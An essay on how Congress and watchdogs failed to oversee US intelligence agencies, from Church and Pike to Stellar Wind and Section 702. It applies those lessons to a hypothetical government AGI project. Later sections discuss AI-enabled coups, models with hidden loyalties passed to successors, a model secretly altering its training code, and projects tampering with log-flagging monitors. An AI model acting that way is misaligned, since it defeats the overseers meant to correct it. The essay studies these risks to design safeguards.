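The 2026 votes suggest that many members of Congress did not share the committee leaders' views, so it may have mattered that the leaders controlled the information and the schedule. Cotton, Grassley, Crawford, Himes and Warner all wanted the program to continue without a warrant requirement, even though Himes and Warner were Democrats and the president was a Republican. In the rest of Congress, opponents of warrantless searches and opponents of Pulte together had enough votes to stop a renewal that the leaders had negotiated.

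| Overseer | Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders who backed renewal without a warrant requirement | Yes | Enough to object | Yes | Defended the program | Acquiescence |
| Democrats who held out over Pulte, June 2026 | Yes | Enough to object | Yes, together | Refused to renew the law while he was the choice | Oversight of the appointment more than of the searches |
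| Republicans who held out for a warrant, June 2026 | Yes | Enough to object | Not without the Democrats | Voted no | Oversight worked in part |

The last verdict is only partial because the critics stopped the renewal without getting the rule they wanted. Until March 2027, the FBI can keep searching Section 702 data for Americans without a warrant, under procedures that Congress last changed in 2024. The expiry date let two groups with different complaints block a law together, but to pass a better one they would have had to agree with each other and find a president willing to sign it.

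## When agencies were carrying out the president's orders

In June 2026, Cotton and Grassley sent a letter inviting the executive branch to draft an order that would let the president authorize surveillance himself. If Trump had signed an order that went beyond the law and the NSA had obeyed it, it would be odd to say only that the NSA had evaded Congress, because the agency would have been doing what the president told it to do.

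This third explanation fits parts of several earlier cases. Bush authorized Stellar Wind, his staff decided who could hear about it, and the White House canceled the briefing that Hayden had agreed to give Harman's committee. On this account, the agency obeyed a president who bypassed Congress and the courts. The four questions still apply, because overseers who weren't told are equally uninformed no matter who ordered the secrecy. But the remedy may differ, because punishing an agency's director does little good if the president told him to keep quiet and can pardon or promote him afterward.

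### Was the CIA a "rogue elephant"?

In 1975, during the Church and Pike investigations, Americans argued about whether intelligence agencies had been carrying out the president's orders. *Looking for a Rogue Elephant* (Haines, 1998) says that CIA officials had never before faced hostile congressional committees. In July, while his Senate committee was hearing evidence about plots to kill foreign leaders, Church told reporters that the CIA might have been behaving "like a rogue elephant on a rampage".

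Pike's committee, by contrast, found the CIA "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President" and of his national security adviser, and said that presidents had sometimes forced covert actions on a reluctant agency. The House voted in January 1976 not to release the committee's report, but the reporter Daniel Schorr gave a copy to *The Village Voice*, which printed much of it.

Each chairman had good examples. In September 1970 President Nixon told the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a socialist who had just won the most votes in Chile's presidential election, from taking office. The agency was to hide the effort from the State and Defense departments. Notes taken at the meeting by Richard Helms, the CIA's director, leave little doubt that Nixon gave the order. But that same year the heads of the intelligence agencies falsely told Nixon in a signed report that the CIA had stopped secretly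 opening Americans' mail. CIA scientists also kept a store of shellfish poison after Nixon ordered the government to destroy its toxin weapons.

The Chile case also shows that an agency can obey a president while evading Congress. Helms later gave senators misleading testimony about Chile and in 1977 pleaded no contest to charges of failing to testify fully.

The plots against Fidel Castro are harder to classify. Church's committee found at least eight between 1960 and 1965 but could not establish that any president had approved them. For a time, CIA officers did not tell even their own director, John McCone. In the 2020 *Interview with Former US Senator Gary Hart*, the agency's chief historian, Robarge, asked Hart, a Colorado Democrat who had served on the committee, whether the CIA had acted alone, presidents had authorized the plots, or the agency had misunderstood what presidents wanted.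 Hart chose "Presidential authority, broadly defined" and said that officials used euphemisms so that the president could later deny having ordered anything.

Speaking 45 years later, Hart said that his friendship with William Colby, the CIA's director during the investigation, had helped persuade him that many excesses began in the White House. Colby had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Church's committee also moved away from its chairman's phrase, finding in its final report in April 1976 that the CIA was not, in broad terms, out of control. The historian John Prados, in *Presidents' Secret Wars* (1986), likewise treated covert operations chiefly as tools that presidents chose to use.

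Pike was probably closer to the truth about covert action as a whole, since presidents and their advisers approved the larger operations. Church's phrase better fits the mail opening and the poison. Nobody is likely to settle the Castro question, because presidents and officers habitually spoke in hints. This lets a president say that he never ordered a killing, and it lets an officer who acted on his own say that he understood what the president wanted.

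### The Justice Department's refusal in March 2004

When a president gives a secret order, executive branch lawyers may be the only people who both know about it and can refuse to help. They refused once during Stellar Wind. The attorney general certified that the program was lawful each time it was renewed. In October 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions guide the whole executive branch. He and Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, reviewed John Yoo's opinions on the program and concluded that they could not defend parts of it, above all the bulk collection of internet metadata. Goldsmith thought he could defend intercepting al-Qaeda's international calls as a wartime power.

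John Ashcroft, the attorney general, agreed with them on March 4, 2004, then fell seriously ill the same day. His deputy, James Comey, took charge and told the White House he would not sign. On the evening of March 10, Alberto Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his signature. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had hurried there first. Ashcroft told his visitors that he shared the lawyers' objections and that Comey was the acting attorney general in any case.

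Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, with Gonzales signing in the attorney general's place, and Hayden kept it running. Comey, Goldsmith, FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he learned only on the morning of March 12 that so many officials were about to leave. His staff had apparently told him little about how serious the dispute was. That day he met Comey and Mueller separately and agreed to change the program to satisfy the Justice Department. A week later he ordered an end to the bulk collection of internet metadata.

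The eight congressional leaders briefed on March 10 did not tell their committees, and neither did the lawyers who objected, so the rest of Congress heard nothing. Because Bush gave way, there were no sudden resignations to prompt questions. *The New York Times* learned of the wiretapping later in 2004 but held its story for more than a year at the administration's request. It reported parts of the hospital visit in January 2006, and Comey described the whole episode to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2007. Even then he could not say which part of the program the lawyers had opposed, and that stayed secret until 2013.

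The lawyers got the president to back down, which no committee or judge had done, though he openly overrode them for about a week first. But they won because several senior officials were willing to lose their jobs in an election year, and no statute can guarantee that. The lawyers objected only to the legal basis for the collection. Four months later Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved it under a different law, and the NSA resumed it.

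### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are meant to make oversight less dependent on one official's courage. A 2014 law gave the NSA a Senate-confirmed inspector general like the CIA's. Both can read their agencies' files. However, the CIA director may halt an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, provided he explains the decision to the intelligence committees.

Inspectors general have been useful when they knew what to investigate. John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, wrote a critical review of the interrogation program in 2004, and ten years later the same office exposed the CIA's search of the Senate's computers. But the NSA's inspector general did not learn of Stellar Wind until August 2002, about ten months after it began. In 2007 Hayden, by then the CIA's director, had an aide investigate Helgerson's office, which was responsible for investigating the CIA.

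On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* describes identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". One went to Robert Storch of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law required for each removal.

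Storch and seven others sued. Government Executive (2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but would not order him to reinstate them. Trump could have dismissed them again after 30 days, and she wrote that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Law & Crime reported that she postponed the rest of the case, including back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to fire officials.

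The notice rule is supposed to give Congress time to object before an inspector general leaves. Under Reyes's ruling, a president who ignores the rule may still succeed in removing the inspector general, and do so a month sooner than if he had followed it.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress created it on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation and later made it an independent agency with five members who serve six-year terms. It can read classified files and publish findings, but it cannot stop a program. In 2014 a majority of the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the phone-records program. In 2023 the board voted three to two to recommend requiring the FISA court's approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans.

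The three members in that 2023 majority were Democrats: Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. On January 21, 2025, a White House official asked them to resign within two days, and Trump fired them when they refused. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had voted against the recommendation. According to EPIC (2025), the board needs three active members to do its work.

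LeBlanc and Felten sued, and their case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had punished the NSA over its alert list in 2009. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes that no statute expressly stops a president from firing board members, but Walton inferred a limit from the board's purpose. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that members would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee if a president could remove them at will. In May 2025 he ordered LeBlanc and Felten reinstated. The government appealed, arguing that Congress would have stated such a limit clearly if it had wanted one, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

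The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order in July 2025 while it considered the appeal, and later postponed the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On June 29, 2026, the justices held by six votes to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, from dismissal by the president. They reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court did not fully define executive power, but said it includes carrying out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The privacy board regulates nobody and brings no cases, so LeBlanc still has an argument, though a weaker one. The appeal appears to be undecided, since James (2026), in *Court Should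 Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the judges on November 13 to side with the board.

A victory would not revive the board on its own. Felten's term had expired, and he could have stayed on only until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would be only two members, too few for a quorum. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum membership rules as one way for Congress to limit presidential control, because an agency cannot act if the Senate refuses to confirm the president's nominees. But the same rule lets a president stop a watchdog from acting by firing members and leaving their seats empty.

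The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board kept working, and their *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) appeared on April 2, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law. A full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum ever voted on the findings. The staff called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and wrote, "The country is safer with it than without it." They judged that the 2024 reforms were working, but worried that agents, tired of audits and afraid of punishment, might now search the program's data for Americans too rarely.

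The staff did more than defend the agencies, disclosing that the FBI's searches concerning sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, had risen from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But they reviewed only changes since 2023, so the review did not cover the board's earlier recommendation of court approval. Because there was no vote, a majority could not repeat that recommendation, and members could not use a formal dissent to show Congress how strongly they disagreed.

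A president can weaken internal checks without firing a watchdog. The office of the director of national intelligence audits Section 702 jointly with the Justice Department. It went through repeated staff cuts during Bill Pulte's brief tenure, according to *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Three theories of who controls the agencies

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith drew an optimistic lesson from the years after 2001. He argued that a wartime president now faces more watchers than ever, including government lawyers, inspectors general, judges, reporters and advocacy groups. They forced Bush to modify his policies, and the modified versions were acceptable enough for Obama to keep many of them. The history of the CIA's interrogations partly supports this. Helgerson's review, newspaper reports about the secret prisons and a 2006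 Supreme Court ruling on the treatment of prisoners all put pressure on the program, and it shrank. But by then the CIA had already held nearly all of its known prisoners, so the pressure came too late for most of them. Goldsmith was also writing before a president fired 17 inspectors general in one evening.

Michael Glennon, a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thinks elected officials matter much less. In *National Security and Double Government* (2015), he argued that several hundred managers in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most security policy, and that the president, Congress and the courts mainly give it legitimacy. The phone-records program fits his argument well. It ran under presidents of both parties, judges renewed it for seven years without a full explanation, and Congress and the FISA court each cited the other's approval.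 The interrogation program fits less well, since Obama banned the harsh techniques by executive order two days after taking office. Glennon could answer that the CIA had last used them in 2007, so the order changed little. That answer does not work for Stellar Wind, because Bush first overruled his own lawyers and then ordered the NSA to stop a collection it wanted to continue.

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, argued in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015) that the agencies put lawyers in charge of protecting liberty, and that lawyers ask whether a program is legal but seldom whether it is a good idea. After the alert-list affair, the NSA built up a compliance staff of about 300, but it did not appoint a civil liberties and privacy officer until 2014.

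Her account explains the aftermath of March 2004 better than the other two do. The lawyers objected on legal grounds, the FISA court supplied a new legal basis, and the collection resumed. Nobody in the dispute had to show that it was worth doing. Harman had met the same attitude in 2003, when she asked the CIA about policy as well as law. But only legal objections stopped anything in 2004, so Schlanger's point is a reason to add people who ask whether a program is wise while keeping as many lawyers.

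### Telling a president's order from an agency's idea

Several kinds of evidence can show whether a president directed an activity or the agency acted on its own initiative. One is a record, made at the time, of who first proposed the activity. A written order helps if it came before the activity and describes it specifically, since a broad order signed early can cover almost anything an agency does later. It also matters what the agency told the president, because he cannot have directed something it hid from him. The best test is whether the agency stops when the president orders it to. CIA scientists disobeyed Nixon's order on toxins, while the NSA complied when Bush ended the internet metadata collection.

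| Activity | Who started it? | Evidence of a president's approval | Did the agency mislead or exceed its orders? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to block Allende, 1970 | Nixon | Helms's notes | It misled Congress, not Nixon | Presidential direction |
| Plots to kill Castro, 1960 to 1965 | Unclear | None conclusive | Officers kept McCone uninformed for a time | Unresolved |
| CIA mail opening, 1970 | CIA | None clear | Yes, Nixon was told it had stopped | Agency initiative |
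| Stellar Wind, from 2001 | The White House asked, the NSA designed it | Repeated written orders | Not in its main design | Mostly presidential direction |
| CIA interrogation, from 2002 | CIA | A detention order, and Bush's later claim that he approved the techniques | Yes, about how well the techniques worked | Both |
| NSA alert list, 2006 to 2009 | NSA | None | Yes, apparently through misunderstanding | Agency failure |

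The interrogation program shows why an agency may have escaped oversight even when the president approved its actions. The CIA gave the White House inflated claims about what its techniques achieved. If Bush did approve the techniques in 2002, he was responsible for authorizing them, but the CIA was still responsible for misleading him about whether they were worth continuing.

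## Which failure is the greater danger in a government AGI project

People who propose or predict a government AGI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs. They say much more about how fast an AGI project should move and how to keep spies out than about who would oversee it.

### Three plans and their overseers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government AGI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to a start-up. He imagined something like a defense contract or a joint venture with the leading AI companies, with a few hundred researchers working in a secure location. He thought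 Congress would probably have to be involved, both to pay for the project and to check it. A footnote says that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." In fact, officials told a few congressional leaders in 1944, and those leaders got the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm key officials, but called the remaining details "a story for another day".

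That November, the *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea an official recommendation. All twelve commissioners approved the report. It urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, and to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. The recommendation does not name an overseer. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would need contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch".

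Harris and Harris (2025) gave oversight the most thought, in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than a hundred specialists. They concluded that if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, with support from the NSA, the CIA and parts of the military. Private companies would do most of the daily work. The department would supervise from a distance but closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They left open how many people should have to approve a major decision and how the project's leaders would answer to elected officials.

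Harris and Harris also recommended "no-year" funding, which does not expire, so that budget fights in Congress could not freeze the project. They acknowledged in a footnote that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. This is a large concession, because an agency that doesn't need new funds next year has less reason to answer the committees' questions.

As of late 2026, there was no public evidence that the government had started such a project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach that checked Aschenbrenner's forecast against events up to May 2026, found that the AI companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, though some of the forecast's deadlines were still years away. The military buys and uses AI from private companies, but putting a defense or intelligence agency in charge of building AGI remains a proposal. Any claim about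 how that agency's overseers would fail is therefore a prediction.

### Why evasion could be the greater danger

An official who wants to run an illegal program in secret normally needs help from people who may refuse or talk. James Comey and his colleagues made Bush change Stellar Wind by preparing to resign, and Edward Snowden exposed the phone-records program by leaking documents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for such help. With AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, the paper argues, a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy.

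A leader could start by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to him. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI project builds a system to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers reject the limits because they would slow the work. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused, including an order to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to one person.

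Forethought warns that such loyalties could be very hard to find, especially if the project's technology were well ahead of its overseers'. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty to the next while behaving well in tests, until the military was using systems that would obey someone outside the lawful chain of command. Researchers have already built models that hide an aim until they can act on it. If a director had such a loyalty built in, his remaining staff could give Congress a false account in good faith. Something similar happened with the NSA's alert list, which nobody at the agency fully understood.

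A few officials might also keep the most capable models to themselves, citing security. They could use them to plan political campaigns, find weaknesses in the law or break into military systems, while everyone outside had weaker tools to detect this. Harris and Harris heard a similar worry at the AI companies, where one researcher thought access to the most advanced work might shrink to a single executive.

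Such a project would need secrecy for good reasons, but that secrecy would also make it easier to evade oversight. Harris and Harris want the project to act against rival AI programs abroad from its first day. If some of those operations counted as covert action, the president could lawfully limit notice of them to the Gang of Eight. Harris and Harris also favor remote sites, partly because local records and public information requests might expose secrets, but reporters and watchdog groups use the same records.

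Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project's demand for electricity would make it impossible to hide from China, so it would be hard to hide from Congress. Any evasion would therefore probably concern what the models could do and whom they obeyed, rather than whether the project existed. Computers can also record every instruction that anyone gives an AI system, which would be a better record than one left by a director briefing a committee chairman over breakfast. But somebody has to decide to keep those records and let outsiders read them, and the FBI's filter tool left none that auditors could use.

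Nobody has seen an AI-enabled coup, and Davidson and his coauthors say the danger depends on AI far more capable than that of 2025. They also expect pressure on developers to build systems that follow the law, not merely a leader's orders. Their argument is strongest where AI would replace staff, because overseers in the surveillance cases often learned the truth only because an insider had a conscience or feared prosecution, and an AI system might do neither.

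### Why acquiescence could be the greater danger

Overseers could also be told everything and approve it because they feared losing to China. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios he would worry less about a lack of regulation than about the United States being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Aschenbrenner describes a scenario in which project leaders might have to choose whether to delay the next model by three months. Tests suggest the model could go badly wrong, and the delay would give researchers time to find out, but a new intelligence report says China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead.

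A committee asked to approve the next step would find it hard to insist on the delay. It would get both the test results and the intelligence about China from the executive branch. A legislator who voted to wait would also take the blame if China won, while one who voted to continue would share the blame with many others if things went wrong. Fear of a terrorist attack had the same effect on surveillance votes for years.

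The committees would also depend on the project to explain what its tests meant. Government officials and AI researchers complained to Harris and Harris that some companies use their policy staff to filter what the government hears. Members of the intelligence committees had trouble asking the NSA the right questions even about telephone records, which are much easier to understand than an AI model. Few people know enough about advanced AI to judge such tests, and fewer still have a security clearance and don't work for the project or its suppliers.

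Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an article by the law professor Ashley Deeks, explains why more disclosure might not help. The first black box is national security secrecy. Congress tries to penetrate it despite "thin staffing, limited expertise, and politics", while courts mostly defer to the executive. The second is AI, because even the people who use and program a system often cannot tell how it reached a result. Even if an agency gave a committee everything it has, the committee might therefore be unable to judge whether a program is lawful or works.

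Deeks is writing about agencies that use AI to make decisions, such as choosing targets from drone footage. Her argument applies more strongly to a project whose product is the AI. It also makes it harder to tell a deceived overseer from a compliant one. If the director honestly tells a senator that nobody understands why a model behaves as it does, the senator still doesn't know whether the model is safe. But she knows enough to refuse approval until somebody can explain the model's behavior, so approving it anyway would be acquiescence.

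Speed makes this worse. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade's progress in a year. If he is right, the 180 days before a president must review a Gang of Eight restriction would contain about five years of progress at the old rate, and the year between the FISA court's reviews of Section 702 would contain ten. If a committee asked the project to pause for a month while it deliberated, it would delay most of a year's worth of research at the old rate.

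Even the report on coups describes people seizing power openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with minimal checks that they obey the law. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts give in to pressure and let him proceed.

Approval would not always be a mistake. Harris and Harris argue that a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would have no democratic checks, and a legislator who agreed could reasonably accept some risk to prevent that outcome. She would still need to know how large the risk was, and she would depend mainly on the project for that information.

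### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

Congress faced a smaller version of this problem in February 2026. The AI company Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, had a usage policy that barred using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". On February 24 he gave the company until that Friday to agree and threatened otherwise to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Common Cause (2026), writing with two other advocacy groups, said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their standard safeguards for the military's unclassified systems.

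This time Congress knew about the dispute while it was happening. The Common Cause letter, sent the day before the deadline, asked the leaders of the armed services and intelligence committees to call Hegseth to testify, demand documents and require regular reports on the AI in classified systems. Senators were already discussing the dispute with reporters. In Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said Congress should weigh in on any tool that could produce mass surveillance. Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, expected a settlement, and said that if Anthropic would not go along, "there are other sources". Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, blamed Congress for never setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

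Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation on February 27. He then formally notified congressional leaders and several committees, including Armed Services and Intelligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, he told them that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Individual Democrats responded first. At an Armed Services subcommittee hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, how Claude could be a security risk when American troops were using it in combat against Iran (Office of Senator Mark Kelly). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced on March 23 that she was investigating both the designation and a contract that OpenAI had announced hours after it. Two days later, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues asked six AI companies about the Pentagon's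 rules for using their products (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). Kelly, Warren and Warner all belonged to the minority party, so they could ask for answers but normally could not compel them.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two senior Democrats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.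 It assigned weapons checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two thirds. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The courts reached decisions sooner, though on a narrower question. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that the company might "manipulate Claude's design" to block uses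 the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges also worried that restricted models might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

The Pentagon could fairly object to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Congress could have settled this by writing the limits itself. Its committees knew about the dispute before the deadline, but their majorities did not delay the designation or get binding rules passed by early December. That is closer to acquiescence than to evasion. Some members seem to have agreed with Hegseth, and others worried about slowing the military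 down. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, saying that "we cannot afford to fall behind" when adversaries are adopting AI so quickly.

Congress also moved more slowly than the executive branch. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and the Senate committee took another three and a half months to finish a draft, which was quick by congressional standards.

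### One decision, two failures

The most important decision in an AGI project might be to let AI take over the research. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress considers automated AI research a threat urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively". Suppose a Defense Department project employs 400 researchers, and its director wants AI models to do nearly all the research by April, leaving 40 people to supervise them. The models have passed most of the project's safety tests, but in three of 200 trials a model changed its own training code and hid the change.

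| Month | If project leaders evade | If overseers acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| January: the director makes his plan | A report to the armed services committees mentions "wider use of coding tools". They could hold a hearing but see no reason to. | The director gives the committees the whole plan. They could question him, or try to bar money for it. They thank him for his candor. |
| February: the project tests the models | The committees get one page saying that the models passed. They could ask for the full results but don't know that anything is missing. | The committees get every result. Two cleared aides notice the three failures, and the project's own testers tell them not to worry. The committees could demand an outside test but fear losing time to China. |
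| April: the models take over and 360 researchers leave | The committees hear of a routine reorganization. One of the 360 could tell them more, at some risk to her career. | The committees know that the researchers are going. They could insist on keeping some of them but do not. |
| July: the models have designed their successor | The director reports that work is ahead of schedule, which is true. Few people remain who could add anything. | A senator asks how the successor works. The 40 remaining staff cannot fully explain it. |
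| October: Congress votes on the budget | Congress could cut the money but has no reason to. | Congress could cut the money, but nobody can continue the research without the models. |

If the project misleads the committees, they never get to make an informed choice, and their best hope is that one of the departing researchers speaks up in April. They have good opportunities to act in January and February if the project tells them the truth, while 400 people still understand the work and could do it without the models.

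By July the two versions look much the same. In both, the committees depend on a director they cannot check and a few supervisors who may not understand the work they supervise. If the models work ten times as fast as the old staff, they have done two and a half years of research since April. A committee that was told the truth in January could now be receiving false reports without knowing it.

### Where the comparison with surveillance fails

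Intelligence programs have usually left the government able to correct itself. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, and the NSA deleted messages it should not have had. Correction had limits, since nothing could undo the CIA's treatment of its prisoners. But an AGI project might change who holds power before anyone reviewed the project. A later Congress could pass a law against what the project had done, but might be unable to enforce it.

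This argument deserves less weight if AI improves more slowly than Aschenbrenner expects, or if several countries and companies keep pace with one another. Overseers would then have longer to notice mistakes, and the project would look more like an ordinary weapons program. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The surveillance comparison is also imperfect, because those agencies collected information, whereas an AGI project would build something that could act.

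No court oversees AI development the way the FISA court oversees surveillance. The judges in the Anthropic cases ruled only because a company lost business and sued, and they were deciding whether the Pentagon could shut out a supplier. No law requires a project to ask a judge before it trains a more capable model or hands its research to AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an expert board with legal power to refuse such steps, but Congress has not created one. A government project would therefore start without even the kind of review the FISA court gave the phone-records program.

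A government AGI project might also fall outside the reporting rules. The duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" covers intelligence activities. If the Department of Energy ran the project as scientific research, the president could argue that most of it was not an intelligence activity. Other committees would have authority over the department, but they would have to assert it over the project and find staff who understood the subject.

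Leaving AGI to private companies would not solve these problems. Companies don't have to report regularly to the intelligence committees about their research. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Forethought thinks company executives could also attempt a coup, but that the danger is significantly higher if a single project leads the field, because no rival would have AI strong enough to expose or resist the attempt. A government monopoly would have that disadvantage even if its officials were more accountable than a chief executive.

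### How acquiescence prepares the way for evasion

Evading oversight could do the most harm in an AGI project, because a small group that secretly controlled the most capable AI might never have to answer to its overseers again. But overseers going along is more likely to come first. The group would need money, electricity, permission to replace its staff and a good reason to keep outsiders away from its best models. Congress and senior officials would probably have to openly grant or at least tolerate most of these, and rivalry with China would give them a respectable reason to do so.

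Past overseers have weakened their own position in this way, through concessions that seemed practical at the time but later helped officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny. The Senate committee kept its interrogation files on CIA computers. Committee leaders habitually accepted restricted briefings, which gave the Bush administration a possible defense for its secrecy about Stellar Wind.

Similar concessions to an AGI project would be harder to take back. With multiyear funding, overseers would lose a yearly occasion to ask questions. If a committee accepted the project's own tests once, the director could call a later request for outside tests a sign of distrust. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project relies partly on people inside the system, such as generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also notes that companies will have automated most of their staff by the time they have superintelligence,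 so a chief executive would not need employees' cooperation to stage a coup. The same could happen in a government project if its overseers let it automate away its staff.

The order could be reversed. A president might restrict knowledge of the project's abilities to a few congressional leaders from the first day, as Bush did with Stellar Wind, and the other members would then have no chance to acquiesce. But those leaders could still choose whether to go along, while the project still employed hundreds of people who could tell them if the director was lying.

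## Safeguards matched to each kind of failure

Most remedies work against either evasion or acquiescence but not both, so an AGI project would need a combination of them.

### Getting the facts to the overseers

The simplest remedy for evasion is to forbid restricted briefings about the project. Its director would have to notify every member of the responsible committees in writing before each major step, and Congress could withhold money until the notice arrived, as it already does for new controlled access programs. Congress voted to limit the CIA's interrogation methods after wider briefings and publicity, but committees that knew about the phone-records program approved it. A director could also meet the requirement with a notice too vague to alarm anyone.

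Overseers who can read the files depend less on the director's summary. Senate staff learned from the CIA's cables what its interrogations were like, which they had not learned from years of briefings. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes requiring agencies to log everything they do with AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behavior to a body such as the FISA court or a congressional committee. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can check.

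That works only if the project does not control the checking. The CIA could search the Senate committee's files because they were on CIA computers, and a project that ran the flagging software could change what it flagged. If the project had also built the model that read the logs, that model might have the same secret loyalty it was supposed to detect. Congress would need its own copy of the logs and a model from another developer to check them. It would also need to know that every way of using the project's models left a log, which was not true of the FBI's search tools.

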